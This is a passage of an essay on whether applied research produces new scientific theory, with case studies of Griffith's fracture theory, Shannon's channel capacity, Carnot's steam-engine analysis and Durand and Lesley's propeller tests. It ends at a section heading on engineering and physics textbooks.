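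Two research groups, led by Albert Fert and Peter Grünberg, discovered the effect in 1988. During the 1990s, industrial laboratories tried to use it in the heads that read data from hard disks. In *Design Rules* (2006), the philosopher Torsten Wilholt treats this industrial work as a characteristic example of research under strong pressure to produce something applicable. At IBM, Stuart Parkin and his colleagues found that neighbouring magnetic layers tend to point in the same direction or in opposite directions, depending on the thickness of the metal between them. The alignment alternates as that metal gets thicker, and it does so for many different metals. This is a general finding that nobody could have made before people could build such layers. But theorists elsewhere did much of the explaining, so the example supports only part of the argument.

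Sometimes the theory takes much longer to develop. High-temperature superconductors conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than physicists had thought possible. In the late 1980s, the historian Norton Wise called this kind of research "practice-driven", because the discovery contradicted the reigning theory and depended on instruments, analytical techniques and knowledge of materials, not on a rival theory. Physicists had no agreed explanation of these materials for decades afterwards.

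### Failures that accepted theory cannot explain

Alan Griffith, an engineer at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, wanted to know how filing, grinding and polishing affect the strength of metal machine parts under repeated loads. In *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids* (1921), he reported that existing theory gave the wrong answer. According to the theory of elasticity, the stress at the tip of a scratch depends on the scratch's shape, not its size. A tiny scratch should therefore weaken a part as much as a deep one of the same shape, but in tests it did not. Ordinary glass also broke at a small fraction of the stress that the forces between its molecules should have withstood.

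Griffith solved the problem by looking at energy. When a crack lengthens, the strained material around it relaxes and releases energy, but it takes energy to create the new surfaces. The crack spreads if the energy released is greater than the energy required. For a crack of length 2a in a thin plate, this gives a breaking stress of

σ = √(2Eγ / πa)

where E is the stiffness of the material and γ is the energy needed per unit area of new surface. A crack four times as long halves the breaking stress. With rough values for glass (E of 70 billion pascals and γ of 0.5 joules per square metre), a crack two thousandths of a millimetre long is enough to reduce the breaking stress to about 150 million pascals.

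Griffith checked the formula by cracking glass tubes and bulbs and measuring when they burst. Other researchers later developed his idea into fracture mechanics, the general theory of how cracks spread. Fracture mechanics is a substantive theory in Bunge's sense, so it counts against Bunge's account.

### The best that any design could do

Someone who has improved a machine many times may wonder whether it is worth trying to improve it further. Testing more designs can't settle this, because the next one might always be better. An answer has to hold for designs that nobody has thought of yet, so it can be based only on what all possible designs have in common. This is why a practical question can lead to a general theory, as it did when the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work any heat engine could deliver.

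Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, answered such a question for communication in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Under standard assumptions about noise, he showed that a channel can carry at most

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

bits per second with as few errors as one likes. B is the range of frequencies the channel can carry, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz, and a signal a thousand times as strong as the noise, can carry about 30,000 bits per second, whatever code engineers invent.

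Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, wrote in 1944 that pointing out what people cannot achieve was one of the most characteristic tasks of technology. Miller, his former student, replies that this is the task of science, and that technology shows by example what people can achieve.

Shannon's work fits neither description. He proved that no code can exceed the limit and that some codes come arbitrarily close to it. He did not say how to construct a practical one, and engineers spent decades looking for one.

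### Whether application only provides the occasion

One could accept these examples and still deny that application produced the theories. A practical problem may lead somebody to an idea, but something else has to show that the idea is true. Bunge held that a law can justify a practical rule, but that the rule's success can never justify the law. On this view, the machine parts led Griffith to think about cracks but are not evidence for his theory.

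Bunge was right that a working device proves little, but applied researchers can also do controlled experiments. Griffith tested his formula by comparing its predictions with the behaviour of glass he had deliberately cracked, rather than by checking whether machine parts had stopped breaking. Boon also describes engineering researchers building experiments to test their models as part of their research.

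Physicists' methods are also less rigorous than this objection assumes. *Science, Technology, and the Science-Technology Relationship* notes that physicists need convenient approximations, rules of thumb, and values fitted to other experiments to test a fundamental theory such as quantum mechanics. Bunge regarded such procedures as typical of technology. If these procedures prevent engineers from justifying a theory, they also prevent laser physicists from doing so.

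The objection that application provides only the occasion for new theory is correct when one group runs into a problem and a different group, with no interest in the application, finds and tests the explanation. Whether this happened is a historical question about each theory, and it may be partly true, as it is for the magnetic layers.

### Whether the result was already deducible

Prandtl's boundary layer follows, at least as an approximation, from the Navier–Stokes equations, which physicists had known for about sixty years. One might therefore say that he worked out a consequence of existing theory and added nothing to it.

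Miller accepts that a successful invention has to follow from true scientific theories, since otherwise science could not explain it. But he argues that deductive logic can't find the useful consequences of a theory, because a theory has endless consequences, most of them of no interest, and nothing marks the useful ones. He compares the engineer to someone who knows how a tune goes and wants to find out its name. A catalogue that lists tunes by name contains the answer but is little help. The engineer can only go through the consequences one by one or have a good idea.

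If everything that follows from a known theory counted as old, mathematicians would hardly ever produce new theory, and neither would many theoretical physicists. The objection is more reasonable if it says that a result is not new when a competent person could have reached it by known methods. This excludes much of engineering. Someone who calculates the loads on a bridge from standard equations may get a number nobody had before, but has not produced a theory. Prandtl's work still counts as new, because no known method would have led him to treat the flow as two regions.

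Griffith's result is even harder to dismiss in this way. The theory of elasticity does not cover the energy of surfaces, so the condition for a crack to spread does not follow from it. Carrier (2007) makes a related general claim in *Theories for Use*, that local models of phenomena in technology contain both theoretical and non-theoretical elements. A conclusion that depends on the non-theoretical elements was not already implicit in the theory.

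No sharp line separates a hard calculation from a new theory. Shannon's theorem follows from his definitions, but nobody before him had defined the capacity of a channel that way, and the definitions were much of the achievement. It seems fair to count a result as new theory if reaching it took a concept or an assumption that specialists in the old theory did not have.

### Whether work that yields theory has become fundamental

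One could also object that Griffith stopped doing applied research when he began to ask why solids break. This objection is circular if the only evidence for it is the theory he ended up with. Research would then count as applied only if it produced no new theory, so no case could count against the objection.

The objection isn't circular if one can tell that a researcher's aim changed without knowing whether she found a theory. For example, she might stop testing samples that resemble the product and start testing ones for which two theories make different predictions. She might also continue after her employer has lost interest, or seek funding elsewhere.

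By this standard, there is some evidence that Griffith's aims widened. His original problem concerned metal, but he experimented on glass, which was simpler to analyse. In his paper he presents the results as relevant both to engineering and to the larger question of what holds solids together, so he seems to have added an aim without giving up the practical one. Carrier (2010), in the published version of *Theories for use*, allows for this because he thinks, like Stokes, that one project can serve both understanding and utility.

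Researchers' own labels for their work are weaker evidence. Hoffman, a sociologist who studied academic artificial intelligence researchers, found that they variously drew the boundary between basic and applied science, reversed it or did away with it, which he calls partitioning, flipping and collapsing. A label applied after a success is therefore little evidence of what the aim was at the start.

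### Whether inquiry stops once the device works

People doing applied work often have a good reason to stop without a theory once they have built the device their employer wanted. Miller observes that explaining an invention scientifically is seldom urgent and may take many years. For example, manufacturers add aluminium hydroxide to certain vaccines because it helps the body produce more antibodies, but how it does so was still in doubt in 2008, long after its use had become routine.

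Carrier took up this worry in an earlier paper, *Knowledge and Control* (2004). He argued that applied researchers often need to understand a process to control it reliably, so their practical aim gives them a reason to continue their research. Boon similarly assumes that a mathematical model will be more trustworthy outside the range of the measurements if it rests on a causal account of the process. An engineer who will use a pump at only one speed can rely on a curve fitted to the data, but one who has to design pumps of many sizes has a reason to find out why the curve has that shape.

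Wilholt's study supports Carrier to some extent. His example leads him to a more optimistic view than the common complaint he starts from, that research for immediate use yields less valuable knowledge than curiosity-driven research. Disk-drive makers needed increasingly sensitive heads to fit more data onto each generation of disks, so general knowledge about magnetic layers was repeatedly useful to them. An industry that can sell the same product for thirty years has less reason to pay for such knowledge.

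This objection therefore gives a reason to expect that applied research rarely produces theory, and does so mainly where people have to solve similar problems repeatedly or will be in serious trouble if a device fails under new conditions. It doesn't show that applied research can't produce theory. Carrier himself claims only that technological change "sometimes" increases theoretical understanding, which he calls "application innovation".

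### Roll-Hansen's case for keeping the distinction

Nils Roll-Hansen, a Norwegian historian and philosopher of science, argued in *Why the distinction between basic (theoretical) and applied (practical) research is important in the politics of science* (2009) that the two kinds of research are worth distinguishing, even if both can produce theory. On his account, applied research depends heavily on advanced scientific knowledge, but researchers do it to solve practical economic, social and political problems rather than to develop that knowledge further.

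He thought people should therefore judge applied and basic research by different standards. Applied research succeeds if it helps solve the problem its sponsor paid for, and the sponsor can reasonably choose that problem. Basic research succeeds if it improves understanding, which other researchers can judge better than a ministry can. A government that uses only the practical standard will be tempted to decide which theories are true by the practical results it expects from them.

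Roll-Hansen had studied an extreme example from the Soviet Union. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko won political support by promising better harvests, and used it against the geneticists who disagreed with him. Many lost their posts, and some died in prison. Soviet officials sensibly wanted science to be useful to farming, but they also treated apparent usefulness as a test of biological theory.

His case is compatible with the claim that application produces theory. It concerns how to judge and govern research, and a project can fail by one standard while succeeding by the other. The claim also requires the distinction, since we can say that applied research produced a theory only if we can tell which research was applied.

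### What counting studies measure

The psychologists Landauer and Dumais describe how a practical problem led them to a new theory of memory. They write that technology usually advances by trial and error, with theory "occasionally sprouting from the process". Finding out how often that happens would require counting cases. Several groups have counted links between research and technology, and people often cite their figures in arguments about basic research.

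In the 1960s the United States Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight to find out what its research spending had achieved. Teams of scientists and engineers examined weapons systems and looked for the pieces of research or development, which they called "events", that had made each system better than its predecessor. Sherwin and Isenson (1967) reported the results in *Project Hindsight*. The National Science Foundation, which mostly funds basic research, then sponsored the TRACES study (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science), which the IIT Research Institute published in 1968. Its cases included the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the video tape recorder.

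| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 20 weapons systems | 5 innovations |
| Period covered | About 20 years | About 50 years |
| Events found | About 700 | About 340 |
| Technology or development | 91% | 10% |
| Research aimed at a practical need | 8.7% | 20% |
| Research with no practical aim | 0.3% | 70% |

The two studies reached very different results largely because of their designs, and each result also suited the study's sponsor. Basic research often takes decades to find a use, so a search that covers twenty years will miss most of it. The Foundation's study went back further and started from innovations that clearly drew on science.

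Ahmadpour and Jones (2017), in *The Dual Frontier*, used citations instead of expert judgement. They analysed 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. A patent that cites an article is one step from science. A patent that cites no article but cites one of those patents is two steps away, and so on. Some 61% of patents led back to an article, and 80% of articles cited at least once led forward to a patent. These connected patents and articles were typically two to four steps from the nearest document of the other kind.

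This is strong evidence that inventions are linked to earlier science, although a citation doesn't prove that the inventor needed the article. But all three studies trace the knowledge that went into a technology, not the theory that came out of it. Tracing the steam engines of 1800 back to their sources would never lead to Carnot's theory, because he published it in 1824. Even if every invention depended on basic research, applied researchers might still have produced a great deal of theory.

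Of the events that Hindsight's teams classified as science, about 29 in 30 came from research aimed at a practical need. Applied research evidently produced some science, at least in weapons laboratories. But a scientific event could be a measurement or the discovery of a material rather than a theory, so the figure is only weak evidence that applied research produces new theory.

Glänzel and Meyer (2003) came closer in *Patents Cited in the Scientific Literature* by studying scientific papers that cite patents. They found that chemistry-related fields cited patents more than other fields did. Such a citation shows that a scientist used something from technology, but it may be only a compound or a procedure. Chemists have many reasons unrelated to theory for citing patents, since a patent is often the first description of a new substance. Practical work can also produce theories without producing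 a patent to cite, as Griffith's did.

Larger data sets now exist, but they have the same problem. In *Reliance on Science*, Marx and Fuegi (2020) matched references on the front pages of patents from around the world to papers published since 1800. Their links again run from patents back to papers, so they are much less useful for tracing where the science came from than for finding which science inventors cite.

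A direct count would have to start from research projects. Somebody would draw a random sample of applied projects from the records of funders and companies, classify their aims without looking at the results, and find out decades later which had led to a theory. They would also need a sample of basic projects for comparison, since most of those presumably don't produce a theory either.

### Three questions for each case

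Without such a count, one can still examine individual cases and ask three questions about each:

- Was the aim practical? The best evidence dates from before the result, such as the problem the researchers had been given or the reason somebody paid for the work. An additional wish to understand doesn't make the answer "no".
- Is the result a theory? A device or a model of one experiment does not count, however useful it is.
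- Did it go beyond the theory available at the time? It must contain a concept, an assumption or a general statement that a competent person could not have reached by known methods.

For Griffith's work on cracks, the answer to all three questions is yes. The industrial research on magnetic layers had a practical aim and produced new general findings, but it is less clear that the laboratories themselves produced a theory. The bridge calculation had a practical aim but produced neither new general findings nor a theory.

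One case like Griffith's refutes the claim that applied research never produces theory. More cases can show that it happens in different fields and by different routes, which is one reason to look at Carnot's work on engines and the aircraft engineers Vincenti studied. But the cases can't show how often it happens, because ten successes could have come from twenty projects or from ten thousand.

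## The steam engine and the theory of heat

In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a 28-year-old French engineer, published *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, a short book about steam engines. These engines already pumped water out of Britain's mines, drove its ships and worked its iron. A steam engine burns coal to boil water, and the steam pushes a piston. The steam then passes into a condenser, where cold water turns it back into liquid. Coal cost money, so engine builders wanted each kilogram to do as much work as possible.

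In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat*, Carnot complained that people understood little of the theory of steam engines, and that attempts to improve them were "still directed almost by chance". He wanted to know whether there is a limit to the work that a given amount of heat can produce, however good the engine, and whether another fluid, such as air or alcohol vapour, would do better than steam. The English edition includes a commentary by the British physicist William Thomson, who later became Lord Kelvin.

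Inventors had already built engines that ran on alcohol vapour, so a wrong answer could waste a lot of money. The best engines in the Cornish mines could lift 195 tonnes of water by one metre per kilogram of coal, about nine times as much as an old engine at Chaillot in France. Without a theory, nobody could tell how close the Cornish engines were to the best possible.

### The ideal engine

Carnot observed that an engine needs cold as well as heat, because the steam could not condense if everything around it were as hot as the furnace. He concluded that heat does work by passing from a hot body to a colder one. When the two bodies touch directly, heat passes between them without doing any work, and the work it could have done is lost. In the best possible engine, therefore, bodies in contact must be at practically the same temperature, and the fluid must change temperature only by expanding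 or contracting.

He described an engine of this kind, consisting of air in a cylinder with a piston, a hot body and a cold body:

1. The air touches the hot body and expands, pushing the piston. It takes in heat and stays at the hot body's temperature.
2. Someone removes the hot body. The air continues to expand without taking in heat, and cools to the temperature of the cold body.
3. The air touches the cold body while the piston compresses it. It gives up heat and stays at the cold body's temperature.
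4. Someone removes the cold body. The piston compresses the air further, which warms it to the temperature at which it started.

The air is hotter while it expands than while the piston compresses it, so it pushes harder on the piston during expansion than during compression. The engine therefore produces more work than it uses, and the air returns to its original state, so the cycle can repeat.

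Every step can also run backwards. The engine then uses the same amount of work and carries the same heat from the cold body to the hot one, as a refrigerator does.

Nobody could build this engine, because heat doesn't flow between bodies at exactly the same temperature. Carnot replied that the temperature difference could be as small as one liked. Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, thinks the difficulty is deeper, because a process that is always in balance and also moving is a contradiction. He therefore treats the ideal engine as the limit of a series of possible engines, each closer to balance than the last, which is enough for Carnot's argument.

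### Why no other engine can do better

Suppose the ideal engine produces 26 units of work when 100 units of heat pass through it from the hot body to the cold one. If it runs backwards, it uses 26 units of work to return 100 units of heat to the hot body. An inventor claims to have an engine that produces 30 units of work from the same heat, between the same temperatures.

If the inventor's engine did better than the ideal one, it could drive the ideal engine backwards. The inventor's engine would carry 100 units of heat down, the ideal engine would carry 100 back up, and 4 units of work would be left over. The pair could produce work forever without using up fuel or anything else. Carnot considered this impossible, and concluded that no engine can do better than the ideal one.

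The argument applies whatever the inventor's engine is made of and however it works. It also applies to two ideal engines with different fluids, because if one produced more work than the other, it could drive the other backwards. The limit therefore depends only on the two temperatures. Carnot called the supposed advantage of alcohol "imaginary". To check, he used published measurements to calculate the work from 1,000 units of heat falling by one degree at about 78 °C. He got 1.230 units for alcohol and 1.212 for steam.

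The choice of fluid still matters in practice. Very hot steam has such a high pressure that it needs extremely strong vessels, while air can be hot without being at high pressure. Carnot advised engineers to make the fluid as hot as possible, let it cool by expanding, and condense it at the lowest temperature possible. This explained why high-pressure engines that expanded their steam through two cylinders were already the most economical. He also suggested using the same heat first on air and then on steam. Power stations that combine a gas turbine with a steam turbine now do this.

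### What Carnot took from existing theory

Carnot accepted the prevailing theory that heat is a weightless fluid, called caloric, which cannot be created or destroyed. He used other physicists' laws relating the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, their measurements of the heat that various gases absorb, and a figure from the theory of sound for how much air warms when suddenly compressed. He took the principle that perpetual motion is impossible from mechanics.

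Sadi Carnot probably owed even more to his father. Lazare Carnot, an engineer, mathematician and general, had published a theory of machines in 1783 that covered levers, pulleys and water wheels. He found that machines lose motion when their parts collide, and that they transmit the most when every change is gradual. Reversible movements were central to his theory. According to Norton, Sadi carried this over to heat engines, with contact between bodies at different temperatures taking the place of collisions. The historian Charles Gillispie, who wrote about the two Carnots in Gillispie and Pisano, thought one could read Sadi's analysis as an application of Lazare's science of machines.

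Norton compares Carnot's book with Thomas Tredgold's *The Steam Engine* (1827), long the standard work on the subject. Tredgold went through the engine part by part, noting, for example, that steam loses less pressure in a wider passage but has more time to cool. He tabulated the properties of water, alcohol, ether, turpentine and other liquids, and concluded that water was the best. This was useful to engine builders, but they could not use his tables to judge liquids he had left out.

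### What survived when heat turned out not to be a fluid

Carnot himself doubted the fluid theory. He wrote in the book that its foundation did not seem to be "of unquestionable solidity", and in private notes he asked whether heat might be a vibration of molecules. He died in 1832. In the 1840s James Joule of Manchester found that friction generates heat, and that a given amount of work always generates the same amount of heat. If work can turn into heat, heat is not an indestructible fluid. An engine that does work must also use up some of its heat, so less heat reaches the condenser than left the boiler.

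This undermines Carnot's proof, as one can see by going through the example again and measuring heat and work in the same units:

| | If heat is a conserved fluid | If heat can turn into work |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor's engine | Takes in 100 of heat, gives out 100, does 30 of work | Takes in 100 of heat, gives out 70, does 30 of work |
| Ideal engine in reverse | Takes 100 from the cold body, uses 26 of work, returns 100 | Takes 74 from the cold body, uses 26 of work, returns 100 |
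| Overall change in the cold body | None | Loses 4 of heat |
| Work to spare | 4, from nothing | 4, from the cold body's heat |

In the second column, the pair of engines turns 4 units of heat into 4 units of work. This does not create energy, so it no longer violates the ban on creating work from nothing. In *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat*, Thomson wrote that Carnot's demonstration "utterly fails", but that its conclusion might still be true.

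Thomson and the German physicist Rudolf Clausius each saved the conclusion by adding an assumption. Clausius assumed that no machine can carry heat from a colder body to a hotter one without outside help. Thomson assumed that no machine can get work by cooling something below the temperature of the coldest object around it. Otherwise, he pointed out, a machine could run by cooling the sea. Each assumption implies the other, and both are now known as versions of the second law of thermodynamics. (The first law is the conservation of energy.)

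Carnot's conclusions that there is a limit to the work an engine can get from heat, that this limit doesn't depend on the fluid, and that a reversible engine reaches it still hold, but some of his numbers were wrong. He estimated that the heat from a kilogram of carbon could lift 3,920 tonnes by a metre. That would take about 38 million joules, but the carbon releases only 29 million joules of heat. His figure for the work from steam falling from 100 °C to 99 °C, however, is within 3% of the modern one. An ideal engine turns so little heat into work over one degree that Carnot's assumption that no heat is lost hardly affects the result.

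### The efficiency limit

Thomson used the ideal engine to define temperature. In 1854 he proposed that the ratio of two temperatures should equal the ratio of the heat that an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. If the engine takes in Qh at the hot temperature Th and gives out Qc at the cold temperature Tc, then

Qc / Qh = Tc / Th

The work is the heat that does not come out again, Qh − Qc. The efficiency is the fraction of the heat that becomes work, so the maximum is

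(Qh − Qc) / Qh = 1 − Tc / Th

The temperatures must be in kelvin, which start from absolute zero and are found by adding about 273 to the Celsius temperature. For a boiler at 150 °C (423 K) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 K), the maximum efficiency is 1 − 313/423, or about 26%. At least 740 of every 1,000 joules of heat must go into the condenser, however well the engineer designs the engine. Using alcohol instead of water would not change the limit, but raising the boiler's temperature to 200 °C would increase it to about 34%.

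The formula depends on Carnot's result being true, even though Thomson defined his temperature scale to fit the engine. If ideal steam and alcohol engines gave different values of Qc/Qh between the same two bodies, his definition would assign that pair two different temperature ratios.

### From Clapeyron to entropy

Carnot's book attracted little attention during his lifetime. According to Wikipedia's *Nicolas Léonard Sadi Carnot*, another French engineer, Émile Clapeyron, published a detailed commentary on it in 1834. He adapted a diagram, associated with James Watt's engines, that plots cylinder pressure against volume. The cycle appears as a closed curve, and the area inside the curve is the work done. Clapeyron was an engineer explaining a theory of engines, so his aim was probably at least partly practical.

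In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), Thomson wanted a scale of temperature that did not depend on how mercury, air or any other substance behaves. Carnot's limit could provide one because it is the same for every substance. Thomson had never seen Carnot's book and knew the theory only through Clapeyron. His problem was one of measurement in physics rather than a practical one, although practical research supplied the data. The French government had ordered the physicist Henri Victor Regnault to measure the properties of steam for the theory of the steam engine. Thomson still thought then that turning heat into work was "probably impossible".

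In January 1849, Thomson's *An Account of Carnot's Theory of the Motive Power of Heat* discussed Joule's discoveries but kept Carnot's assumption for the time being. Clausius published his new proof in May 1850, and Thomson found his own early the next year. Their main problem was theoretical, because Carnot and Joule both seemed right but contradicted each other. Thomson still paid attention to engines, though. He calculated results for real steam and, according to the historian C. W. Smith, discussed Carnot's principle with his brother James, an engineer.

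Clausius defined entropy in 1865. When a body takes in a small amount of heat dq at temperature T in a reversible process, its entropy S rises by

dS = dq / T

In the example above, the boiler loses 1,000 joules at 423 K, so its entropy falls by about 2.36 joules per kelvin. An ideal engine passes 740 joules to the condenser at 313 K, which raises the condenser's entropy by the same amount, so total entropy does not change. A worse engine that does only 100 joules of work passes on 900 joules. The condenser's entropy then rises by about 2.87 joules per kelvin, and the total increases by about 0.5. The second law can be restated as the rule that total entropy never decreases. As Norton points out, this rule also covers chemical reactions inside living cells. Entropy belongs to a general theory of heat, and this last step shows little sign of a practical aim.

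### Who produced the theory

Some people read this history as proof that engineering produced a fundamental law of nature. Carnot's 1824 book contains the ideal cycle, the use of reversibility and the argument about coupled engines. Thomson credited the central proposition to Carnot and Clausius, and described the reasoning in both new proofs as "strictly analogous" to Carnot's.

Others would say that Carnot raised a good question and that physicists with different aims built the theory. Carnot did not state the second law and did not need it, since the ban on perpetual motion was enough for his proof as long as he assumed heat was a fluid. Physicists found they needed another law only when they tried to reconcile his result with Joule's.

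Steam engines didn't expose Carnot's mistake either. By his own figures, the best of them turned only about 7% of the coal's heat into work, and such a small loss would have been hard to detect among all the heat that escaped through the chimney and the walls. Joule's experiments provided much better evidence than the engines did. This fits Bunge's view that working machines are poor evidence for the theory behind them.

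Each reading is correct about a different result. Carnot's applied research produced the theory that every heat engine has a maximum efficiency set by the two temperatures it works between. Physicists whose aims were mostly not practical produced the second law as a separate law, and later the concept of entropy. Their work still depended on Carnot's, because they reused his argument as well as his question. The conservation of energy alone would have given them no reason to look for a second law.

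### The three questions applied to Carnot

Carnot's aim was practical, though he also wanted principles that would hold for "all imaginable heat-engines". His book begins with what engines do for mines and ships and ends with advice on building them, including a warning that saving fuel often matters less than safety, durability or cost.

The result is a theory that covers every heat engine and explains why some are more efficient than others. It also has consequences for gases outside engines. Warming a gas by one degree takes more heat if the gas is free to expand than if its volume is fixed, and Carnot deduced that the difference is the same for equal volumes of all gases at the same pressure. This is very nearly true of ordinary gases. In Bunge's terms the theory is substantive, because it is about heat and the things heat acts on.

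It is harder to decide whether Carnot's work went beyond existing theory, because he borrowed so much. If he only applied the principles of his father, Lazare, to one more fluid, he did not add much. Norton considers whether Carnot saw his work this way, but notes that Carnot never said so. However, Lazare's theory contains nothing about temperature. Someone who knew it well would still have had to realise that contact between hot and cold bodies wastes the power to do work, and then devise a cycle that avoids such contact. No method available in 1824 led to either step, so Carnot's work did go beyond existing theory.

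## Propellers, control volumes and engineering theory

An engine builder could use Carnot's limit to work out how efficient an engine might be, but not how a particular engine would perform. Designers usually need to know both. Walter Vincenti, the aeronautical engineer who listed six kinds of design knowledge, studied how they learn the second. His book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) collects historical studies of aviation, including one of a long series of propeller tests at Stanford University and another of control-volume analysis, a way of calculating forces and flows that engineering students still learn.

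### Why propeller designers had no usable theory

In 1916 an aircraft designer could not reliably calculate how a new propeller would perform. In 1889 Robert Froude, a British naval engineer, had published a theory that treated a ship's propeller as a thin disc that speeds up the water passing through it. The theory related the thrust to the change in the water's speed but left out the shape of the blades. The Polish engineer Stefan Drzewiecki had included the shape by dividing each blade into narrow strips and treating each strip as a small wing. But his method needed measurements that few people had, and in its simple form it left out how the blades disturb the air that reaches them.

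In *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* (1917), the Stanford professor William Durand listed fifteen things that might affect a propeller's performance, including its diameter, the outline and thickness of its blades, the stiffness of the wood, the density and viscosity of the air, and the speeds of flight and rotation. He thought there were far too many for anyone to work out a formula that covered them all.

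### Forty-eight wooden propellers

Durand and his colleague Everett Lesley decided to measure what they could not calculate. In the autumn and winter of 1916–17 they installed a wind tunnel in which a fan drew a stream of air, 5.5 feet across, through a sealed room. They tested model propellers 3 feet in diameter, which they shaped by hand from sugar pine, and chose the models by combining five features:

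- The pitch was 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times the diameter. (Pitch is the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it moved through the air like a screw through wood.)
- The pitch was either the same along the whole blade or varied according to Drzewiecki's method.
- The average width of the blade was 15% or 20% of the propeller's radius.
- The outline of the blade was nearly straight or curved and tapering.
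- The driving face of the blade was flat or curved.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 propellers. The experimenters ran each one at many rotation speeds, mostly in winds of about 30 and 40 miles per hour, and measured its thrust and its torque, the twisting force needed to turn it.

To measure torque, they put a coiled spring in the drive shaft, with a disc at each end. An electrical contact on each disc touched a brush once per turn. If both contacts touched at the same instant, the operator heard a click in a telephone receiver. A load twisted the spring and stopped the clicks, so the operator moved one brush around until the clicks returned. The angle through which he moved the brush showed how far the spring had twisted.

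Vincenti called this kind of research parameter variation. The experimenter repeatedly measures how a device performs while systematically changing its design or its operating conditions. Vincenti argued that engineers can use it to get the design data they need when no adequate theory exists. Durand and Lesley still relied partly on theory, since they used Drzewiecki's method to determine the shape of half their models.

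### From a model to a full-size propeller

Measurements on a 3-foot propeller are useful to a designer only if they also say something about an 8-foot one. Durand used dimensional analysis, which finds how quantities must combine for both sides of an equation to have the same units. He concluded that two propellers of the same shape behave alike if they have equal values of V/ND, where V is the speed of flight, N the number of turns per second and D the diameter. This ratio is the distance the propeller advances in one turn, measured in diameters. The thrust is then

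T = C ρ D² V²

where ρ is the density of the air and C is a number that depends only on the propeller's shape and V/ND. The experimenters could therefore measure C on a model and use it for a propeller of any size.

In Durand's worked example, an 8-foot propeller turns 20 times per second at 72 miles per hour, or 105.6 feet per second, so V/ND is 0.66. From his curves he calculated a thrust of 347 pounds and an efficiency of 74%. A 3-foot model in a 40-mile-per-hour wind has the same V/ND at about 1,780 turns per minute. The full-size propeller has 7.1 times the model's D² and 3.2 times its V², but it works at 3,000 feet, where the air is about 7% thinner than at sea level. Its thrust of 347 pounds therefore corresponds to about 16 pounds on the model.

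Durand knew that the rule was an approximation. To account for viscosity exactly, he would also have had to keep the product DV the same, which would mean testing the 3-foot model in a wind of 192 miles per hour. But to account for the compressibility of air, he would have had to keep V the same, at 72 miles per hour. He showed that a model can meet all the conditions at once only if it is identical to the original. Even surface roughness is a problem, because a perfect scale model would have proportionally smaller bumps and so would be smoother than the original.

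Durand therefore ignored viscosity, arguing that this causes little error because the air around a propeller is so turbulent. He also cited experiments suggesting that compressibility and the bending of the blades usually had small effects. He admitted that only experience, not abstract reasoning, could justify these omissions. As a first check, he and Lesley tested four propellers of the same shape, from 30 to 48 inches across, and got nearly the same values of C.

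Durand had also planned from the start to check the models against full-size propellers in flight. Durand and Lesley later made this comparison for five propellers in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model Tests* (1926).

### What the tests produced

The main results were curves of thrust, torque and efficiency for each of the 48 shapes. Durand redrew them as charts suited to the way designers worked. For example, a designer who knew the engine's power, the aircraft's speed and the number of turns per minute could read off the propeller's diameter. Durand and Lesley's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II* extended the programme to 16 more propellers and to one with adjustable pitch.

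The aim was clearly practical, since Durand listed factors and coefficients for design as the first purpose of the work. The curves were new, but they are measurements rather than a theory. They don't explain why one blade pulls harder than another, and they can't be used to predict what a very different blade would do. The scaling rule is general enough to be part of a theory, but Durand obtained it by a known method. The propeller tests therefore meet the first of the three conditions but not the second, although they did add another kind of knowledge.

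*Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's Propeller Tests* used the measurements to examine the accepted explanation of how propellers work. It compared the speed of the air behind the propeller with the speed of the blade tips, each divided by the speed of flight, and found a linear relation under flight conditions. The slope depended mainly on the effective width of the blades. This is a step towards theory, though it came from other people's analysis of the data.

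### Accounting for what crosses a boundary

A control volume is a region of space chosen for analysis, such as an imaginary box around a jet engine. In control-volume analysis, an engineer tracks what enters and leaves the region, and can often use this to find the total force on a device without knowing what happens inside.

Suppose the box moves with an aircraft and contains its propeller. Every second, ṁ kilograms of air enter the front of the box at speed v₁ and leave the back at speed v₂, both measured relative to the aircraft. The air carries in momentum ṁv₁ and carries out ṁv₂. If the flow is steady, the momentum inside the box stays the same, so the propeller must supply the difference. By Newton's second law, it therefore pushes the air backwards with a force of

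F = ṁ(v₂ − v₁)

By Newton's third law, the air pushes the propeller forwards equally hard, and this push is the thrust. If 100 kilograms of air per second speed up from 50 to 70 metres per second, the thrust is 100 × (70 − 50), or 2,000 newtons. The calculation assumes the air pressure is the same all around the box. For a jet engine, it also leaves out the small mass of the fuel.

An engineer can calculate the energy in the same way. The air gains ½ × 100 × (70² − 50²) joules per second, or 120,000 watts. At 50 metres per second, the thrust delivers 100,000 watts of useful power to the aircraft, so the efficiency cannot exceed 83%. A larger propeller could get the same thrust by speeding up 200 kilograms of air per second from 50 to 60 metres per second. That takes 110,000 watts, which raises the limit to 91%. Whatever the shape of the blades, this limit is higher when the propeller produces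 the same thrust by speeding up more air by a smaller amount.

Froude's theory is an early example of this reasoning. He also found that the fluid passes through the disc at the average of its entry and exit speeds. For Durand's 8-foot propeller, his theory implies that about 190 kilograms of air per second speed up by 8 metres per second, and that the efficiency cannot exceed 89%. The measured efficiency was 74%. Friction on the blades and swirling air behind them account for much of the difference, and designers needed tests like those at Stanford to measure it for a particular blade.

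### Engineering and physics textbooks

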